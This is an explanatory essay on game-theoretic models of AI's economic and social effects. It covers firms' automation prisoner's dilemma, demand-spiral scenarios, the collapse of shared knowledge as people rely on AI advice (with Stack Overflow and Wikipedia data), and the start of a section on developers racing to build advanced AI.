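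| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| This firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

A firm gains 0.045 by automating 65% instead of 35%, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and managers can't escape it even if they understand it perfectly. A firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if nobody had automated anything.

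### Worse off than what?

In this example, the owners still do slightly better than before AI, gaining 0.016 per task, while workers' income falls to 54.5% of what it was. If the firms held back together, the owners would gain 0.061 per task and workers would keep 75.5% of their earlier income.

If displaced workers recover none of their old pay, ℓ rises to 0.5 and the owners lose by both baselines too.

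| | Workers recover 30% of their pay | Workers recover nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share automated, firms choosing separately | 65% | 63% |
| Share automated, firms choosing together | 35% | 20% |
| Owners' gain per task, separately | 0.016 | −0.072 |
| Owners' gain per task, together | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| Workers' income, separately | 54.5% | 37% |
| Workers' income, together | 75.5% | 80% |

The owners end up poorer than they were before automation if displaced workers recover less than about 25% of their pay. A small change in how much pay those workers recover can therefore determine whether automation makes the owners poorer or only leaves them less rich than they could have been.

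These figures are in money terms, so they overstate the harm to workers. The firms in the model still do every task, with either people or AI, so when customers spend less, production stays the same and prices fall. Workers whose income falls by 45% therefore lose less than 45% of their purchasing power. How much less depends on what they buy from other industries and how much outside customers spend in this one.

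### When the trap disappears

The trap depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they find equally good jobs, ℓ is zero and firms automate the right amount. If they find jobs that pay 20% more, each automated task adds 0.10 to total sales. The firms as a group would then do best if each automated 80% of its tasks, but each would stop at about 71%, because most of the extra sales would go to its competitors.

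TMCnet reports that the researchers expect pay to fall because AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. This forecast is an assumption of the model.

The gap can also disappear if AI becomes easy enough to use, though it grows first. If k falls from 1 to 0.65, each firm acting alone automates everything, but together the firms would choose 54%, so the gap grows from 30 to 46 percentage points. If k falls to 0.35 or less, the firms would also choose full automation together, which closes the gap.

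With k at 0.3, workers' income would fall to 30% of its old level, while owners would gain 0.20 per task. No agreement among the owners could improve on that gain. The workers would be right to object, but because their loss makes owners richer, no appeal to the owners' own interest could fix it.

More competition widens the gap. A single firm would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and with very many firms, each would automate close to 70%. The gap also widens if AI produces more per task than a person does, because each firm then hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating, but those gains cancel out when they all do so.

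### Six policies

Tsoukalas and Hemenway Falk tested six policies. Here is what they would do in the example, with k back at 1.

| Policy | Firms choosing separately automate | Together they would choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Six firms agree to hold back | 40% each, and 65% at the seventh | 35% |
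| Retraining raises recovered pay to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, so it raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates. It helps workers but does not change how much the firm chooses to automate. Higher profits could even attract new competitors, which would widen the gap.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30% of every firm's profit, whichever choice earned a firm the most before tax still earns it the most after tax.

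Sharing profits with workers returns some money to customers, but workers spend only half of it on these firms' products. Even if workers received all the profits, each firm would still automate 61%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

An agreement among six of the seven firms would raise each member's gain from 0.016 to about 0.048. The seventh firm would gain 0.091 without joining, and any member could gain another 0.031 by breaking the agreement. Bargaining between a firm and its staff can't solve the problem, because most of the harm falls on the owners of other firms.

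Retraining narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 17, mainly by making more automation worthwhile. It closes the gap only if displaced workers recover all their pay.

The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the sales its automation costs the others, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 here. After the tax, automating another task is worth as much to the firm as it is to all seven firms together: 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, before the extra cost of harder tasks.

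How much owners and workers gain, however, depends on who receives the tax revenue. The tax raises 0.105 per task. If the government returns it to the firms in equal shares, each gains the full 0.061. If it gives everything to workers as equal payments, their income rises to 86% of its old level, but the owners gain only about 0.009, less than they would with no tax. Returning at least a seventh of the money to firms would leave both groups better off than without the tax.

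A government would also have to set the rate without knowing ℓ. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax based on too low an estimate of the harm leaves part of it unpriced. Some error is tolerable in this example, because a tax of only 0.15 would remove three quarters of the owners' loss. A harder problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

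The finding that only the tax works also depends on the game having a single round. If the seven firms met repeatedly and used grim trigger, the payoffs above would make restraint worthwhile whenever the next round counted at least half as much as the current one, as in the fishing example. The researchers reply that firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and that automation is hard to reverse. Those are good reasons to doubt an agreement among thousands of employers, but weaker reasons to doubt one among a few large firms.

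### From a single loss to a spiral

The model has only one round, in which firms automate 65% of their tasks, so it can't show a decline over time. Falling sales don't lead any firm to automate more, because its rivals' choices reduce its profit without changing how much automation is most profitable for it. The model therefore contains a shared loss that no firm can escape by acting alone, but no reinforcing loop. The researchers accept this, and TMCnet describes their result as a mechanism for a demand "death spiral", not a judgment about whether one will happen.

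CitriniResearch's February 2026 scenario, written as a memo from June 2028, added the missing step, in which companies whose sales fall protect their margins by cutting more staff and buying more AI. By then, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38%. CitriniResearch called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors took it seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it had helped cause a market dip, possibly the first due in part to self-published fiction.

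Citrini argues that companies will keep automating when sales are weak, even though struggling companies usually invest less, because they can pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its spending on AI quadruples, while the combined cost of staff and AI falls from $105 million to $90 million.

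In the scenario, layoffs also reduce spending more because they fall mostly on high earners. A product manager earning $180,000 loses her job and then earns $45,000 driving for Uber. Citrini says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and estimates that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would reduce discretionary spending by 3–4%. Professionals who lose their jobs then struggle to pay their mortgages, and banks lend less, which adds a second feedback loop.

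Even the crisis Citrini describes, a disaster for most people, isn't lose-lose compared with where people started. Owners of computing power become enormously rich, and Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue.

### A stress test of the spiral

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turned a similar story into equations. They follow the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. It was 56% in the United States at the start of the simulation, and it changes as follows:

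change in labour share = −(tasks lost to AI) − β × (shortfall in demand) + (new tasks for people).

The middle term completes the feedback loop. A lower labour share reduces spending, so firms sell less than they expected and respond by automating more. β measures how strongly they respond.

The shortfall arises because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners spend 15 cents, so moving a dollar from wages to profits removes 70 cents of consumer spending. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46% while output stayed the same, consumer spending would fall by about 13%. Chen notes that estimates for owners are higher than 15 cents, at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, consumer spending would fall by about 8%.

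The result depends mainly on how fast AI improves compared with how fast new tasks appear. These are Chen's results over ten years if governments do nothing.

| Growth in AI capability per year | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | A slow fall in the labour share, much like the historical trend |
| 20% | Consumer spending falls by 5–12% |
| 40% | Consumer spending falls by 15–30% |

For comparison, American consumer spending fell by 5% in the recession of 2007–2009. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That proportion depends on the ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

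There are bigger problems with the mathematics. Chen gives a formula for how fast AI must improve before the decline runs away. If we leave out new tasks, it is

(1 − 0.85β)/(0.85β) × 0.15,

where 0.15 measures how readily firms replace workers with AI. With Chen's β of 0.30, this comes to about 44% a year, and new tasks push it higher. Yet Chen presents 40% a year as an example of runaway decline. The equation used to find the threshold also has the feedback backwards. In it, a stronger response to weak demand pulls the labour share back towards its resting level, whereas in a spiral it should push the labour share further away.

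The simulations show what could follow from Chen's assumptions, but they don't establish where the tipping point is. The value of β is also largely a guess. Chen chose it to match the speed of earlier falls in the labour share, without separate evidence that firms automate faster when sales disappoint. The model gives roughly the modest gain in output that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected from AI if β is close to zero, adoption is slow, and job losses aren't concentrated among big spenders.

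The loop can also run through debt, when people who lose income default on their loans. Chen estimates that a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of defaulting within a year, and that permanently losing 20% of that income raises the chance to 18%. Defaults would lead to a wider crisis only if many borrowers lost income at once and could not renegotiate their loans.

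### Possible brakes

Citadel Securities (2026) replied to Citrini that a technology can improve itself quickly without companies adopting it quickly. New technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the most profitable uses run out. Its February report found that daily use of AI at work was roughly stable, and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. These were reasons to doubt that mass displacement was imminent. But because adoption is also slow at the start of this pattern, we can't infer from these findings how far along it was.

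Citadel also expected heavy demand to raise the price of computing until people became cheaper than AI again for some tasks. But in Citrini's scenario, an AI agent costing $200 a month replaces the manager earning $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary. Rising computing costs could protect jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper, but they would do little to prevent the layoffs Citrini worries about most.

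A deeper objection is that production creates income. In Citrini's own example, the $30 million that employees lose goes to others. AI suppliers receive $15 million more, and the company keeps the other $15 million unless it cuts its prices. Citadel argues that spending can't collapse while output booms, because if measured output rises, somebody must be buying it.

This is a good reply to the idea of "ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. It doesn't rule out a slump, though, because output could simply fall to match spending. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked out when that might happen. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. People also do 38 units of spending regardless of income. With a labour share of 60%, the average person spends 62 cents of each extra dollar,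 so output is

38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

If AI cuts the labour share to 5%, the average falls to 23.5 cents. Suppose cheaper goods raise the fixed spending from 38 to 40. Output is then 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52. The economy could produce far more than before, but it produces about half as much because owners already have most of what they want.

Whether output shrinks depends largely on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. With fixed spending at 40, output shrinks if the labour share falls below 57%. If cheaper goods raised fixed spending to 57, output would shrink only if the labour share fell below 33%, and if they raised it to 76, only below 6%. We don't know which level of spending is most realistic, since that depends partly on goods nobody has invented yet.

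This calculation also leaves out investment. Owners who don't spend their profits may use them to build factories or data centres, which gives other people work. Imas estimates that in the extreme case, investment would have to rise from 15% to over half of output to prevent a fall. Lower interest rates would encourage investment, but there may be a limit to how far they can fall. He concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because the change will be more gradual, people will find new things to want and governments will step in, but he expects weak demand to hold back growth.

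History gives some reason to expect new jobs. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the argument that occupations which adopted computers heavily grew faster than others, because lower costs created so much new demand. CitriniResearch accepts that such arguments have been right for two centuries, but answers that every earlier new job needed a person to do it, whereas AI keeps improving at the jobs displaced workers would move into. The disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and evidence from past technologies can't resolve it. AI may take longer to replace workers in jobs that depend on physical presence, legal responsibility or trust.

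Central banks can also cut interest rates, which helps borrowers and can prevent a credit crisis. But lower rates can't make a product manager cheaper than an AI agent, so on their own they may only slow the spiral. Government transfers to households act on it more directly. A universal basic income doesn't change how much firms automate in the layoff model, but it keeps customers spending, and stopping a spiral depends on that spending.

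Citadel may be right that democratic governments would respond, but they would also have to respond in time. In Chen's simulation with AI capability growing 20% a year, a large transfer within six months keeps the labour share above 40%. With a smaller transfer that arrives after more than two years, the labour share falls by over 40%. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, while unemployment insurance starts almost at once.

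### Jobs and spending in late 2026

The American economy showed few signs of a demand spiral by early December 2026. According to the Hindustan Times article *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025. Layoffs were low, and unemployment was 4% in November.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its job figures for the previous two months by 78,000. Unemployment is low partly because the labour force has shrunk, by about 1.04 million over a year according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Economists pointed to retirement and tighter immigration rules. Some displaced workers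 may also have given up looking for work, though the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November.

Consumer spending doesn't fit the spiral well either. It was flat in October after inflation, according to Marketplace's *Why consumers are being more patient and putting off purchases* (2026). But in the third quarter the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3%, and consumer spending and private investment together at 5.8%, according to PJ Media's *Growth Was Stronger Than We Thought, and Then October Came* (2026). Personal income rose 0.7% in October, though partly because of a one-off health insurance rebate, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

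A collapse in demand would normally push inflation down, but Global Times' *US core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Petrol prices and tariffs account for some of the inflation, so it doesn't prove that demand is strong. But the Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.75% and 4%, so it could cut it substantially if demand weakened.

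New investment, one of the brakes that Citadel described, seems to be working for now. Spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Hindustan Times credits this construction with part of the rise in factory and construction employment, which grew by 101,000 and 95,000 jobs respectively between January and October after falling in 2025. But a finished data centre needs fewer workers than a building site, so these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

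The evidence of losses in jobs that AI can do is mixed. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026), but employment in information and in professional services changed little in November. Some companies have made very large cuts, and the payments company Block cut 40% of its staff. Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, argues that such companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are using AI as an excuse. Both AI and overhiring could have contributed to the cuts, and a company's announcement doesn't show how much each did.

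Chen found that, across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups most exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and the additional slowdown after 2019 could have been due to chance. Exposure had no clear relationship with employment.

Citrini's scenario resembles the late-2026 figures only on pay. In the scenario, wages fall behind prices during 2026. They probably did in reality over the year to November, since average hourly pay rose by only 3%. But AI is the cause in the scenario, while expensive fuel and other price rises explain at least part of the actual squeeze.

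None of this refutes the scenario, which has the economy in recession by the second quarter of 2027, still some months away. A spiral could also be hard to spot early, because companies may stop hiring long before they lay people off, and high earners can live on savings for several months. Profits may be a better warning sign than layoffs. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so falling profits across an industry that was replacing its workers with AI would be evidence for the layoff trap. For the spiral, there would also need to be evidence that the firms with the weakest sales then automated faster than the rest.

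## AI and the shared stock of knowledge

A programmer who spends an afternoon fixing a strange bug can post the problem and its solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, which can save others with the same bug an afternoon. If she asks an AI model to fix the bug instead, she may have working code within minutes, but the exchange leaves no public record for others to use.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when many people make the second choice. In the model, AI advice can improve each person's decisions today while eroding the shared knowledge that makes the advice useful. Under some conditions the shared knowledge disappears, which the paper calls knowledge collapse. This model runs over time and contains a reinforcing loop, unlike the layoff model.

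### Private learning and its by-product

An investor needs to know how shares and bonds work, which is general knowledge useful to everyone, and how much risk she can afford, which is useful only to her. In the simplest version of the model, her decision succeeds only if she gets both right.

Let X be how precisely people know the general facts, and Y how precisely she knows her own situation. G is the chance that knowledge of a given precision is good enough, so it rises towards 1 as precision grows. She chooses her effort, e, to maximise

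G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α.

The last term is the cost of effort, and α is above 1, so each extra hour costs more than the one before. Her knowledge of her own situation is

Y = y₀ + λe + A,

where y₀ is what she knows already, λ is how much she learns from effort and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

While studying her own finances, she also learns something about markets, and a little of that reaches other people. The public stock therefore changes like this:

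1/X(next) = 1/(X + μNe) + D.

N is the number of people who share what they learn, μ is how much each unit of effort adds to the shared stock, and D is how fast the world changes. New diseases and programming languages make old knowledge less useful, so the stock shrinks when people stop learning, even if nobody forgets anything.

She stops studying when a little more effort would cost as much as it brings her:

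e^(α−1) = λ × G(X) × g(Y),

where g is the slope of G. More accurate advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y), so she studies less. A smaller public stock lowers G(X), which also makes her study less, because knowing her own tolerance for risk is of little use if she doesn't understand shares. This completes the loop. AI advice reduces effort, less effort shrinks the public stock, and a smaller stock reduces effort again.

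### When the stock collapses

Whether knowledge can collapse depends first on how strongly effort responds to its return. In the model, the elasticity of this response is ε = 1/(α − 1), so a 1% fall in the return reduces effort by about ε%. Knowledge can collapse from a positive level only if ε is above 4.

The threshold of 4 comes from the case where the stock, X, is very small. Keeping the stock from shrinking then takes effort proportional to X². The return to effort is proportional to √X, so the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to its return. If ε is above 4, then as X shrinks, their effort falls faster than the effort needed. This is a demanding condition, because even at an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return would have to cut effort by 34%.

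If ε is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level wherever it starts, though better AI advice lowers that level. If ε is above 4, the result depends on the AI's accuracy. When accuracy is below a threshold, the stock settles at either a high level or zero, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. When accuracy is above the threshold, the stock falls to zero wherever it starts.

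Suppose 20 million people pool their knowledge and ε is 10, with λ = μ = 1, y₀ = 0.5 and D = 0.25. The table shows the chances of being right, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Own situation, with AI's help | Tipping point for general knowledge | General knowledge in the long run | Both right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 22% | 95% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 95% | 57% |
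| 66% | 55% | 94% | 61% |
| 68% | 70% | 88% | 60% |
| 71% | – | 0% | 0% |

At first, better AI does almost no harm, because people still study enough to keep general knowledge near its maximum. Between 66% and 68%, the loss of general knowledge starts to outweigh the better advice. Once AI brings people above about 69%, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Long before that, the tipping point rises, so a community using AI could fail to recover from a shock it would have survived without AI.

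MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". When ε is below 4, there is no sudden collapse, but welfare still falls towards zero if the advice becomes accurate enough.

### Early users gain and later users lose

Suppose the community has settled at 66%, and then an upgrade raises the figure to 71%. In the model, a generation of users has no specified length.

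| Generation of users | General knowledge | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 94% | 61% |
| First | 94% | 66% |
| Second | 88% | 62% |
| Third | 84% | 59% |
| Seventh | 70% | 50% |
| Eleventh | 57% | 41% |

The first two generations are better off than people were before the upgrade. The third is worse off, and by the seventh, people do no better than those in a community that never had AI. Everyone is still making their best available choice. A member of the first generation who ignored the AI would be right 49% of the time instead of 66%, and the public stock of knowledge would hardly change, because she is one of 20 million contributors.

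Even a binding agreement to study harder would leave everyone in the first generation worse off, because in the model, what people learn reaches the public stock only in time for the next generation. In the fishing example, by contrast, both countries gain when both set low quotas. Here the next generation would benefit, but it can't yet offer anything in return.

The model has a lock and a reinforcing loop, but it isn't strictly lose-lose, because the first users would lose something by holding back. It comes closer to lose-lose when the same people live through several rounds, as real people do. A young programmer who benefits from AI this year may spend the next thirty years working with a smaller public stock of knowledge.

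### A halt, a cap or a bigger pool

Acemoglu and his co-authors propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If knowledge has already fallen too far, the government would first suppress the advice completely, then allow it up to the level of accuracy that is best in the long run.

The halt matters because it lowers the tipping point. Suppose general knowledge has fallen to 45% in the example. Capping the AI at 66% would be too late, because the tipping point with that cap is 55%. Without AI, the tipping point is only 22%, so people would study more and general knowledge would return to 77% in one generation. The government could then allow the AI again, up to the cap.

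The recovery would require that generation to be right less often, 23% of the time instead of the 30% it would have reached with the capped AI. This loss doesn't affect the proof that the policy is best, because the proof uses average welfare over an unlimited future, and a temporary loss doesn't change that average.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) doubt that governments could do this, because no developer wants to make its own product worse and countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They think limits are more realistic within single professions, some of which already regulate advice.

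Better pooling of knowledge avoids the sacrifice. If 60 million people instead of 20 million shared what they learned, AI at 71% would no longer cause a collapse. General knowledge would settle at 90%, and people would be right 63% of the time. But the returns diminish, since the threshold for collapse eventually rises only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), found that in a related model, AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improved learning. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

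### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers asked 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). But the site was already shrinking. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives totals of 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, and mentions moderation that many newcomers found hostile. If questions had kept falling at the 2016–2022 rate of about 8% a year, people would have asked about 1.05 million in 2025, but they asked 108,981.

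*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users couldn't easily get ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, where early versions of it were little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. They fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts, and readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't just replacing poor questions.

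The number of routine questions fell most. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes Neha Sharma and Simin Li's study of 9.3 million questions. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks questions about the programming language Python for three years after the release. The share classed as advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share classed as basic fell to 6.7%. The researchers conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions fell sharply. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

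In some online communities, people have kept asking one another for help. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, where AI is a poor substitute for other people. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

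Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. They found differences as large as those in published studies, because the communities were already drifting apart. That is a good reason to distrust small early estimates, perhaps including the 25% for Stack Overflow. But this earlier drift is a much less plausible explanation for a 99% fall in under four years.

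### Fewer readers on Wikipedia

There is better evidence that Wikipedia has lost readers than that it has lost writers. In May 2024, Google began putting AI summaries above its American search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly didn't have the summaries yet. Visits from search engines to the English versions fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French.

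The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier and blamed AI, according to Pew Research Center. The Signpost (2026) cites a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025, but its writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason.

The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. If articles became thinner as a result and attracted even fewer readers, the decline would reinforce itself. So far, though, the link between readership and editing looks weak. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,206 popular, recently created articles with versions written by ChatGPT's underlying model. After ChatGPT's release, articles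 that closely resembled the model's version lost readers relative to the rest. They may also have lost edits, but that result was statistically weak and disappeared for articles more than ten months old.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of editing on English Wikipedia. It found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release, but little evidence that AI had altered the long-term trends.

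### Lost knowledge or moved knowledge

Fewer public questions don't necessarily mean less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now do the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), said that critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with its disappearance.

AI companies can learn from their users' conversations, so some of the knowledge in them may reach other people through the next model. The stock would then shrink less than expected from the question counts. But as del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors note, those conversations belong to the companies. The public and rival developers would lose access to knowledge that used to be free.

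None of these studies tests the step that makes the model a loop, in which a smaller public stock of knowledge makes people less willing to learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching instead for AI advice getting worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. So far the opposite has happened in programming, where AI has become much better at hard problems. This doesn't refute the original model, in which the AI's advice stays accurate throughout a collapse but people lose the ability to use it.

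### Effort that doesn't depend on the payoff

Kallel and El Louadi question the assumption that people cut their effort sharply when its private return falls. Nobody has measured this elasticity, which determines whether knowledge can collapse. Doctors and lawyers have licences, liability and reputations to think about, and many people learn because they are curious. The model's creators accept part of this, saying that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive, in which case AI reduces general knowledge without eliminating it.

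Elasticity probably differs between fields, so a collapse in one wouldn't imply a collapse everywhere. Stack Overflow shows that people can stop sharing very quickly when an easier option appears, even on a site that ran on goodwill and reputation, but its decline doesn't measure how much less they learn.

Kallel and El Louadi also recall that Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful. They see the long record of similar false alarms as a reason to be cautious about the current alarm over AI, though they concede that AI can replace reasoning itself, which writing and printing couldn't.

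### Older people who pass on what they know

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins challenges the assumption that everybody is alike and lives for one period. Robbins draws on research into human evolution showing that grandmothers help younger relatives survive by passing on food and skills. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers play a similar role. They teach because they care about their students, their reputation or their field, so they may keep teaching even if AI advice for their own decisions improves.

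Even a small, steady flow of knowledge from such people would change the model, because zero would no longer be a steady state. The benefit would depend on the size of the flow and whether it lasts. Today's experts learned their trade before AI could do the work for them. If young people now learn less, there will be fewer experts to teach the next generation, so this flow could also stop decades later.

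### AI that makes discoveries

The most serious challenge is to the assumption that only people add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are now available to all biologists. They add that AI can help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report.

Mathematics supplies newer examples. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models that solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that such checks are good at catching.

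Acemoglu and his co-authors anticipated this objection in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI produces itself. They add a constant flow, S, to the public stock:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + μNe + S) + D.

In the example with AI at 71%, general knowledge fell to zero. If AI discoveries add a twentieth of what people were adding before the upgrade, general knowledge instead settles at 84%, and people are right 59% of the time, almost as often as before. If AI adds only a tenth as much, general knowledge settles at 58% and people are right 41% of the time. At least with these numbers, a modest flow of real discoveries can prevent most of the damage.

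More accurate advice still lowers the stock, but only because this extension holds S fixed. If the progress that improves AI's advice also speeds up its discoveries, S would rise along with A, and the stock could grow even as people study less.

Whether AI adds to shared knowledge depends largely on whether anyone can check what it produces. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) models a case where AI content adds little, because systems trained on earlier systems' output lose accuracy and variety. That assumption is already wrong for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in minutes. It is more plausible for medicine, where it can take years of trials to find out whether a new treatment works, and for other fields where finding out the truth still takes time and human effort.

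## The race to build advanced AI

Many people who build advanced AI say that they would like to slow down, but that no company can do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that blamed "intense competitive pressure". Governments say much the same about each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

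These statements describe a race that leaves everyone worse off and that no developer can escape alone. To be a lose-lose trap, the race would also have to reinforce itself, with each developer's speed frightening the others into going even faster.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is its ability minus its safety level, and the team that makes the most progress wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winning team's safety level. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the teams' enmity.

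Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's ability is higher by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. To win instead, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, and it would then get roughly s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win.

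| Leader's advantage, Δ | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A leader can use its lead to take precautions, but two evenly matched teams give up all of theirs. If e is 1, the follower gets 0 whether a disaster happens or its rival wins, so it has nothing to lose from a disaster.

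Knowing how well a rival is doing can be dangerous in this model, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out. A leader that discovers a rival close behind has to cut its safety level to stay ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that secrecy can also be dangerous. In its model, two firms keep adjusting their speed, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking a truce. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether developers can still react to what they learn.

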